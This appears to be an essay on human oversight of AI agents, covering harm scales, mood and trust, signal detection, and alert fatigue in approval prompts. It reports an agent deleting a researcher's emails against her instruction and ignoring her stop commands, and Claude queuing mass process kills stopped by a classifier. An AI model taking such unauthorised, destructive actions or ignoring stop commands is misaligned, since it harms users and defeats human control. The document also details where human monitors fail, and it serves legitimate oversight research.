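Nobody gets hurt in a simulator crash, but the harm from an agent's mistake varies much more widely. Anthropic graded real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file that anyone could recreate scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Most actions are near the bottom of that range. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones. Many of these would be harmless, since sending a customer the right email is irreversible too. But rare actions can have very large consequences, which the average doesn't show. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand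 groups of running programs, and it had queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier stopped this before it began.

Because of this range, an overseer has to decide whether an odd-looking command is an emergency at all, whereas every hazard in the 2020 experiment called for a prompt lane change. Stopping every such command would mostly interrupt harmless work, but allowing them all would eventually let a harmful one through.

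Stakes also affect how people feel. The film clips raised or lowered drivers' arousal for reasons unrelated to the road, and the drivers knew that a collision couldn't hurt them. An overseer who sees a live database disappearing is aroused by the task itself, and may also be afraid of losing data or a job. This fear could focus attention on the problem, which a shooting in *Schindler's List* doesn't do, or it could be strong enough to make clear thinking harder. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers has the same limitation as the driving simulators, because a wrong click put nobody's own work at risk.

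### An inbox in February 2026

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenClaw is open-source software that people can connect to their email and other services. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts it at hundreds. The published accounts agree on the main events, but they rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

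Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent was archiving old mail from some of her other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete in this inbox, her main one, and to do nothing until she said so.

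That instruction was the only approval step, and it worked only as long as the agent retained it. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the agent lost it through compaction. When the record of a long job outgrows the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave things out. The main inbox was much larger than the test one, so weeks of good results on the test inbox couldn't have revealed the problem. This is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits the order of events.

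The agent then began deleting mail without asking. Yue got no takeover request, so she had to notice the deletions herself. She can't have taken long to understand them, since the agent was doing exactly what she had forbidden. Deciding to stop the agent was just as easy, because no reading of her instruction allowed it to continue.

The takeover failed at the next step, when Yue repeatedly told the agent from her phone to stop and it carried on. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* recounts that she then ran to the Mac mini running the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended its processes by hand. The agent afterwards produced a message acknowledging that it had broken the instruction and apologising. Gmail, which Yue was using, keeps messages in its bin for 30 days, so how much she could recover would depend on whether the agent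 had moved them there or erased them permanently.

The delay came from the stop control, which Yue could use only at her computer. Suppose the agent was deleting two emails a second and she needed a minute to get there. It would have deleted 120 emails in that time. Reacting 0.19 seconds sooner would have saved less than half an email, while a stop button that worked from her phone would have saved nearly all of them. Driving experiments have had no reason to study this kind of delay, because a driver's brake pedal is within reach.

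Yue's description suggests that she was highly aroused, but we can't tell from this case whether that helped or hindered her. Nobody measured her arousal, and there is no calmer overseer in the same situation to compare her with. Alarm may have made her run faster, but it may also have kept her typing commands into a phone when she could already have been running. The failure also caused her arousal, whereas the film clips in the driving experiment changed drivers' arousal before anything had gone wrong.

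Collecting more cases like this one wouldn't settle the matter either, because published incidents would make overseers look more alarmed and less successful than they usually are. This story spread because the agent did visible damage and its owner worked on preventing such failures. An overseer who calmly stops an agent after the second email has no reason to post about it.

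## Mood, trust and spotting an agent's mistakes

Summer Yue could tell at once that her agent was wrong to delete her emails. Most overseers have the harder job of judging whether something plausible is a mistake. A good mood might help them think of more ways the work could have gone wrong, or it might lead them to trust the agent and not check.

No published experiment seems to have put people overseeing AI agents in different moods and counted the mistakes they caught, although one may exist, since the field is new and scattered. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who checked an agent's code without any attempt to change their mood, and of people who took advice from an AI while researchers manipulated or measured their emotions.

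### Where people miss an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

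Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded.

They hadn't simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. The published counts show where the 43 failures occurred:

| What went wrong | Cases |
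|---|---|
| Never tested a risk specific to the task | 29 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Someone checking the billing code could have exposed the defect immediately by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed it, however often they did so. Two-thirds of the failures happened because people never tried a test like the charge and refund, so mood could make the most difference at this step.

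Other influences were large. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The overall rate also rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Even if mood has an effect, it could matter less than skill or feedback.

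Dissanayake and colleagues recorded heart activity and breathing with a watch, and neither measure differed reliably between the defects people fixed and those they missed. Arousal fell gradually over the session while detection improved, but participants were also gaining practice, so this doesn't show that being calm helps. Both measures were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a brief moment of alarm.

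A visible failure may have made people more suspicious for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. The failure may also have annoyed them. The workload questionnaire they filled in after each task includes a question about frustration, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't report whether frustration played a part.

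### Sensitivity and criterion

Catching more mistakes isn't automatically better oversight, because an overseer who stops every action catches all of them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how well people work with AI must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, names the four possible outcomes, which apply equally well to an agent's actions:

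| | The action is bad | The action is good |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer stops it | Corrective override (a hit) | Detrimental override (a false alarm) |
| The overseer allows it | Detrimental adherence (a miss) | Correct adherence (a correct pass) |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s, summarizes these outcomes in two numbers. It assumes that each action looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but some look routine, and some harmless ones look alarming.

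Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It describes how well the overseer tells bad actions from good ones. The criterion, *c*, is how suspicious an action must look before the overseer stops it, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

share of bad actions stopped = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*)

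share of good actions stopped = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A researcher who has observed the two shares can work backwards, using *z* for the inverse of Φ:

*d*′ = *z*(share of bad stopped) − *z*(share of good stopped)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of bad stopped) + *z*(share of good stopped)]

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. The first row shows an overseer in a neutral mood, and the others show effects a good mood might have.

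| | *d*′ | *c* | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mood | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| More trusting | 1.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 11% |
| Less discerning | 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| More discerning | 2.0 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| More discerning and more trusting | 2.0 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

The trusting overseer and the less discerning one both stop 60% of bad actions, so a study that counted only the mistakes people caught wouldn't show the difference between them. Being more suspicious could help the trusting overseer catch more bad actions, but it would mostly make the less discerning one interrupt more good work. The less discerning overseer needs better information or more time. The trusting overseer may not be doing worse, since that depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare bad actions are.

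The same problem affects Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If they had also blocked 1% of harmless commands, their sensitivity would have been 1.23 and their criterion 1.71, meaning they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but required a lot of evidence before blocking one. If they had blocked 10% of harmless commands, their sensitivity would have been only 0.18, close to guessing.

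Signal detection theory treats the overseer's evidence as fixed, but an overseer can open the file or run another test. Someone who trusts the agent may do neither, and will then find it harder to tell good actions from bad ones. Trust can therefore lower sensitivity as well as raise the criterion. To find out which had happened, a researcher would have to record what people looked at.

### Experiments on emotion and AI advice

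Researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld have run several experiments on emotion and AI advice. In their usual task, a person chooses how much risk to take in a lottery. Software recommends a level of risk that suits the person's answers to a questionnaire, and the person may then change the choice. A common measure of the change is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final choice − first choice| ÷ |advice − first choice|

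Someone who first picks 3, receives a recommendation of 7 and settles on 5 has a weight of advice of 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

*Human Emotions in AI Explanations* (Thommes, Lammert and colleagues, 2024) compared people with high and low arousal. The high-arousal group followed the AI's advice more when it came with a short explanation than with none, while the low-arousal group preferred no explanation. There was no similar pattern for valence. This is some evidence against the idea that pleasant moods make people generally more accepting of AI. However, the researchers grouped people by self-reported arousal rather than inducing it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

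In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, Lammert asked half the participants to stay neutral and analytical, then made everyone angry. According to Lammert's dissertation, *Human Factors in XAI* (2025), participants followed the AI's advice more when it came with an explanation, and those told to stay neutral also followed it more. Because everyone was angry, the experiment can't show whether anger itself makes people more or less willing to follow an AI.

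Neither experiment provides much evidence about how well people catch mistakes. A recommendation that suits a person's appetite for risk isn't right or wrong in the way that deleting a folder can be, so following it more often doesn't show better or worse judgment. An instruction that calmed overseers and made them accept more of an agent's actions could do harm.

A newer experiment from the same group suggests that moderate arousal makes people less accepting of AI advice. *Between excitement and composure*, a Paderborn University press release, reports that 73 participants imagined particular situations and then worked on either a solvable or an impossible task. Those with low or high arousal were more likely to follow the AI's recommendations than those with moderate arousal. The researchers suggest that moderately aroused people examine the advice more critically. They may instead have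 been more likely to reject any advice, good or bad, which would be a lower criterion with no gain in sensitivity. An impossible task is also frustrating, so it may have changed valence along with arousal.

The closest thing to a test of whether mood affects how well people catch an AI's mistakes happened by accident. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*, Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025) asked 15 students to spend five minutes remembering a frightening event and 9 to remember a happy one. A virtual robot then explained how each of their questionnaire answers had affected its estimate of their appetite for risk. Because of a programming error, it gave most of them a wrong explanation of their answer about their attitude to the future. When the researchers later asked how that answer had affected the estimate, 80% of the frightened group agreed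 with the robot, compared with 44% of the happy group.

The percentages are only weak evidence that good moods help people spot errors, because they represent 12 of 15 people and 4 of 9, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p value of about .10. Richter and colleagues also suggest that the difference may have had nothing to do with spotting errors. People may have answered a question about the future according to how they felt at the time, and the happy answer happened to contradict the robot. Across all the explanations, the induced emotion had no significant effect on understanding (p = .108).

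Arousal during the explanations was linked to poorer understanding. Software detected sudden bursts of arousal from participants' faces, and each additional burst was associated with about 36% lower odds that a person had understood the explanation (*e*^−0.45 = 0.64, p = .015). The bursts may have interfered with understanding, or people may have reacted because they were already confused.

In a student project, *Man, Machine, or Something in Between?*, Napora (2025) made people anxious, confident or neutral before they guessed how much money was in jars of coins. Their emotions hardly changed how much they used advice from a person or an AI. Napora gives no sample size and suggests that the emotions may have been too weak to have an effect, so the study adds little evidence.

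Pressure may improve judgment. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), paid online workers used AI advice to spot fake reviews. Those with more to lose made better use of the advice and were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, which is the outcome that matters for oversight. But having money at stake gives people a reason to work harder as well as to feel tense, and the extra effort could explain the whole result.

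### The case that a good mood helps

Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory holds that pleasant emotions widen the range of things people notice and consider doing, which helps them build skills and relationships over time. The prediction that drivers in a good mood would take over more smoothly is also based on this theory. If the theory is right, a cheerful overseer should be more likely to think of testing a refund.

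Fredrickson and Christine Branigan tested the first part of the theory in 2005, in two experiments with 104 students. The students watched film clips that left them amused, content, angry, anxious or neutral. In one experiment they saw a figure made of smaller shapes, such as a triangle built from little squares, and chose which of two other figures looked more like it. Students in a pleasant state were more likely than neutral ones to match the overall shape instead of the small parts. In the other experiment they listed what they felt like doing. Those in a pleasant state listed more things than neutral students, and those in an unpleasant state listed fewer.

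Neither task had a right answer. Seeing the triangle before the little squares reflects a preference rather than a skill, and an agent's mistake may be in a small detail. For example, a delete command can look fine as a whole but have one wrong character in the folder name. The longer lists are more relevant, since thinking of tests resembles thinking of things to do, but they don't show that the additional ideas were any good.

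Later work weakened the evidence that a happy mood widens visual attention. In *Happy but still focused* (2013), Bruyneel and colleagues reported failures to find this effect. Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones had already found in 2008 that the kind of pleasant feeling matters. People who had watched a film of delicious desserts attended less to the overall shape of things than people who had watched one of cats in funny situations. Desserts make people want something, and wanting seems to narrow attention. An overseer who is excited because a release is nearly finished may be in a state more like that of the people who watched the dessert film.

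Zieger and colleagues found that happy drivers understood less of what was happening on the road than angry or neutral ones, and suggested that the happy drivers' attention may have been so broad that they neglected important details. If broad attention can explain both better and worse awareness, the theory doesn't predict which an overseer will have.

Research on programmers is closer to the job of overseeing AI agents. Graziotin, Wang and Abrahamsson (2014), in *Happy software developers solve problems better*, gave 42 computer science students a planning puzzle and a creative writing task. The happiest students did better on the puzzle but showed no significant difference in creativity, where broaden-and-build would most clearly predict a difference. The researchers measured the students' feelings without changing them, so being happy and being good at puzzles could have a common cause.

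Khan, Brinkman and Hierons did induce moods in *Do moods affect programmers' debug performance?* (2011), by showing film clips to 72 programmers before a debugging test. The clips affected performance, most clearly when they differed in how arousing they were. Debugging closely resembles much of what an overseer does, but a programmer who is debugging already knows that something is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants mostly failed because they had no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

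### The case that a good mood harms

A second theory predicts that happy people check less. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a review, describes the affect infusion model, which holds that people in a bad mood process information carefully and in detail, while people in a good mood rely more on simple rules of thumb. Overseers have many such rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone relying on the second assumption would miss the silent defects.

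Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East applied this idea to lying in *On being happy and gullible* (2008). Participants watched a film that made them happy, sad or neutral, then judged video interviews with people who denied a theft, some of whom were lying. Sad participants were more sceptical and better at detecting the liars, and happy participants were more trusting. More sceptical people will catch more liars even if they are no better at telling them from honest speakers, so the number of liars caught can't by itself show that sadness improves judgment. Checking an agent's report also takes a different skill from judging an interview, because the overseer has no facial expressions or nervous pauses to go by but can compare the report with the files.

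Emotions also change how much people trust others. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008) describes earlier experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer in which anger lowered trust, while happiness and gratitude raised it, even though the emotion had nothing to do with the person being judged. In the paper's own two experiments, people who felt grateful for an unrelated reason were more trusting and more receptive to advice than people in a neutral state, and angry people were the least receptive. The advice was good, so following it made people's judgments more accurate. If it had been bad, the grateful participants might have done worst.

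In an online experiment, Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026, *Age, anger, and gratitude*) asked 132 adults to recall neutral events or events that had made them angry or grateful. The recall task didn't produce the intended emotions, so the experiment neither supports nor contradicts the earlier result.

The most relevant study of trust in machines is Stephanie Merritt's *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011). Participants watched clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. Merritt measured their attitudes and reliance on the system at five points. Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout. Early on, only liking predicted how much they relied on it. Trust became a predictor later. Their beliefs about the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance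 at any point.

If overseers behave the same way, someone might approve an agent's first few actions because the agent is pleasant to work with. A longer track record might not correct this, because reliance in Merritt's study still depended on trust and not directly on judgments of accuracy. But relying on a system is a mistake only when the system is wrong, so higher reliance alone doesn't show that happy people miss more errors.

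The results of the robot study by Zieger and colleagues are less clear. Mood had no significant effect on the 48 drivers' scores on three scales, which measured general trust in automation, trust based on evidence and trust based on an emotional bond. The differences appeared in two individual items on the emotional-bond scale. Angry drivers were less likely than the others to say they would feel a loss without the robot. When the robot was reliable, happy drivers reported more emotional investment in working with it than neutral drivers did.

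Two significant items among many could easily be chance, and neither concerns whether the robot was right. Mood also made no significant difference to how often drivers followed the robot's suggestions to take over. But with only 16 drivers in each group, a difference would have to be about one standard deviation, which is very large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The writing task also hadn't clearly made the happy group happier, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of happiness on trust.

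In *Thinking, Feeling, and Acting with Generative AI*, a survey of students, those who reported more enjoyment, curiosity and enthusiasm about using AI rated their AI-supported work as higher in quality (β = 0.214, p < .001). Enjoyment might make people less critical, but getting good work from an AI is also a reason to enjoy using it.

Overseers shouldn't rely on anger to correct for trusting an agent too much. The angry taxi drivers switched the automation off unnecessarily more often, and they took over later when they needed to. An overseer who behaved like that would interrupt more good work without stopping bad work any sooner.

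### What would decide between the two cases

Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if they count both kinds of error. A good mood should raise sensitivity if it helps people think of what could be wrong, and raise the criterion if it makes them more trusting. Both could happen at once, as in the last row of the illustrative table, where the overseer tells good actions from bad ones better than before but stops fewer bad ones (69% instead of 77%). Researchers who counted only the mistakes overseers caught would then conclude that the good mood had made overseers worse at the job.

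Researchers would also have to record which files people opened and which tests they ran. If happy overseers ran fewer tests, any fall in sensitivity would more likely be due to trust. If they ran just as many but chose less revealing ones, the problem would be their thinking.

Asking people how much they trust the agent can't replace either measurement. In one of Lammert's experiments, people were more likely to follow the software's advice when they got a short explanation than when they got none. But those who followed the advice without an explanation reported more trust than those who had received the short one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) predicts that people with high trust will accept more wrong recommendations and people with low trust will reject more correct ones. Testing that requires a record of which recommendations people accepted and whether each one was right.

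The source of the mood also matters. Zieger and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who came to trust an automated car were more likely to look happy, so trust can produce a good mood as well as follow from one. An overseer who is cheerful because the agent has just done ten jobs well has some reason to trust it with the next, unlike one who is cheerful because it is sunny. Comparing the two would show whether the mood itself changes what people let through.

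## Repeated alerts, boredom and long watches

Drivers in the 2020 film-clip experiment got four alerts in about an hour, all for real hazards. A developer answering permission prompts can face dozens or even hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic, and most of the commands are probably safe. Driving experiments therefore can't show how people respond to their two-hundredth alert of the day. Studies of security warnings, hospital alerts and X-ray screening are more useful here. They suggest that people miss a much larger share of harmful cases when such cases are rare, but researchers disagree about whether low arousal contributes much to this.

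### What a high approval rate shows

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, its figure was 97%, which it takes as a sign that many users click by reflex. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who reads every prompt and blocks only the harmful commands will approve 99.9% of prompts, just a tenth of a percentage point less than one who approves everything without reading. If harmful prompts are that rare, nearly all of the 3% of prompts that users reject are for harmless commands. Users may reject these because the agent chose a clumsy method or because they changed their plans.

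Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people do push back on some requests. But users can reject a plan for many reasons that don't apply to a routine command, and this comparison doesn't measure attention either.

Planted commands are better evidence because the right answer is known. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early. For example, people who click quickly get through more prompts. Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it explains the smaller part of the problem, since the testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought the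 habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work with similar tools.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as the other developers (61% compared with 67%, p = .38).

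Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

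Some prompts are also hard to judge however attentive the overseer is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

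### Habituation to a familiar warning

"Alert fatigue" covers at least three processes. In habituation, people respond less to a signal as it repeats, and changing how the signal looks should restore the response. People may also learn, often correctly, that alerts rarely matter, in which case a new design won't help for long. In the vigilance decrement, people miss more rare signals as a watch goes on, and rest should reverse this.

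*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the best field experiments on habituation. For three working weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from an app store they believed had nothing to do with the researchers. They were told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. They saw about five warnings a day, and over a third contained a forbidden request.

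Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warning kept changing its appearance, sometimes with an animation, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

The risks were the same in both groups, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. It is about two-thirds of the 32-point fall among students who saw the fixed design. The other 11 points need another explanation, since the group that saw changing warnings had a fall of that size too. Perhaps the students noticed that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, or they got bored with the study.

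### Learning that alerts rarely matter

Clinicians get alerts from hospital software in numbers closer to those an overseer of AI agents gets. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. The rate at which they accepted reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they got per appointment, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

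If habituation were the cause, clinicians would have accepted a new reminder less and less often over time. Acceptance fell this way for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues conclude that clinicians were struggling to pick out the useful alerts from many uninformative ones.

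Six reminders are not many, though, and the new ones probably looked like the old ones, so clinicians may already have been used to the format. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. Accepting a reminder also isn't always the right decision, because clinicians often have good reasons to override one.

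Experiments on visual search do measure accuracy. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005. In a simulated baggage check, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One reason is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

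Professionals also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in everyday work and 12% in the session, where half the cases had cancer.

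Harmful prompts may be rarer than any of these targets. Suppose an overseer gets 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Over 100 days, 20 of the 20,000 prompts would be harmful. The overseer would miss an average of 1.4 of them at a 7% miss rate and 6 at a 30% miss rate.

Even 30% may be too optimistic, because one in 1,000 is a tenth of the lowest rate in Wolfe's experiment. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches to study targets rarer than Wolfe's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found only 27% of illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. But the players were also looking for other illegal items, so targets overall weren't so rare, and some of the rare items may have been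 harder to recognise.

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Harmful prompts let through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage images, target in half of them | 7% | 1.4 |
| Baggage images, target in 1% of them | 30% | 6 |
| Items present less than 0.15% of the time | 73% | 14.6 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86% | 17.3 |

The range is wide because the tasks differ in more than how rare the target is. For example, a gun in a suitcase is easier to recognise than a dangerous command is for someone who doesn't know what it does.

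Giving each prompt little attention can be a reasonable choice. If 20 more seconds on every prompt cut the miss rate from 30% to 7%, the overseer would spend about 111 more hours reading over the 100 days and stop 4.6 more harmful commands, or one for every 24 hours of extra reading. That is well worth the time if the command would delete a company's live database, but far too long if it would overwrite a scratch file. However, the overseer has to decide how closely to read a prompt before knowing how much harm the command could do.

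### Do reviewers trust agents more, or just look less?

People who review agents' code also approve more of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Meanwhile, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

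In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, a growing workload and habituation. They favour habituation, combined with a heavier workload, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most (ρ = −0.56). But better code would produce the same correlation, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to comment on. The code may have improved, since all the agents they compared received updates in 2025 and reviewers may have become better at instructing them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly. To tell justified trust from inattention, researchers would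 have to check how many defects the reviewers let through.

### Long watches and arousal

The vigilance decrement is a bigger concern for overseers who let an agent run and watch what it does than for those who approve each step. A line in a running log may scroll past in a second, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until the overseer answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, in which people watch for brief signals, and radiology, where a radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary.

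In Norman Mackworth's classic vigilance experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They caught about 84% in the first half hour and about 74% in the second, with little further decline. Under some conditions, performance can start to fall within five minutes.

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue against the traditional explanation that the monotony of watching a pointer lowers observers' arousal, so they become drowsy and miss things. They cite brain-imaging studies that link the decline in performance to changes in the mental resources available for the task. People also report feeling less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is harder. Grier (2003) likewise attributes failures of vigilance to a decline in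 information-processing resources rather than a loss of arousal.

The debate between underload (boredom) and overload explanations isn't settled. Helton and Russell (2015), who describe the resource theory, note that other researchers have been looking for a compromise between the two. Distress doesn't rule out boredom, since being made to watch something dull for an hour can leave a person restless and irritable as well as understimulated.

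The two theories imply opposite remedies. If monotony lowers arousal, an overseer should do better with more stimulation, such as a second task or lively music. If watching uses up mental resources, a second task would make things worse, and an easier display or a shorter shift should help. Breaks should help under either theory, because they interrupt the monotony and allow recovery, so an experiment in which breaks helped would not show which theory is right.

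In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 63% rated at least five of ten activities involved in supervising agents as very or extremely mentally demanding, even though 83% said agents had reduced their workload. The activities they found hardest were understanding code they hadn't written and tracking changes across files. The difficulty of these activities has little to do with waiting for a rare signal, so the survey only weakly supports the resource theory.

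The driving experiments on mood can't settle this either, because their films lasted only a few minutes. An exciting film might help an overseer who is drowsy after an hour of watching a log, but it might add to the strain on one who is already tense. Its effect would probably fade long before the shift ended.

### Fewer prompts

Sending people fewer messages helps them take in each one. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering the content by 41%. They also cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it withdrew irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. The second result is weaker evidence, because pharmacists had presumably been overriding the irrelevant alerts anyway, so removing them would lower the rate even if nobody became more attentive.

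The best test with AI agents had discouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

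| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person wrote standing rules first | 10.9 | About 40% |

People who wrote rules got fewer prompts, but they blocked significantly less than people who reviewed every action one by one. This was mainly because they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then said yes when asked. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

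This experiment is a weak test of alert fatigue, though. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so there was little fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight.

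People asked to approve each action blocked four times the share of unrequested actions that Anthropic's testers did. Unrequested actions were far more common than in Anthropic's test, at 39% of the total, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Either difference could have helped people catch more of them. Clearer prompts are worth trying even if the number of prompts stays the same.

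The timing of an alert also matters. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and having no interest in an alert about something else. An overseer who is answering email when an agent's prompt appears may feel the same way. The agent could save its less urgent questions for a natural pause.

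### Automatic screening

Software that screens actions doesn't get bored. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier did just as well late in a long session as at the start.

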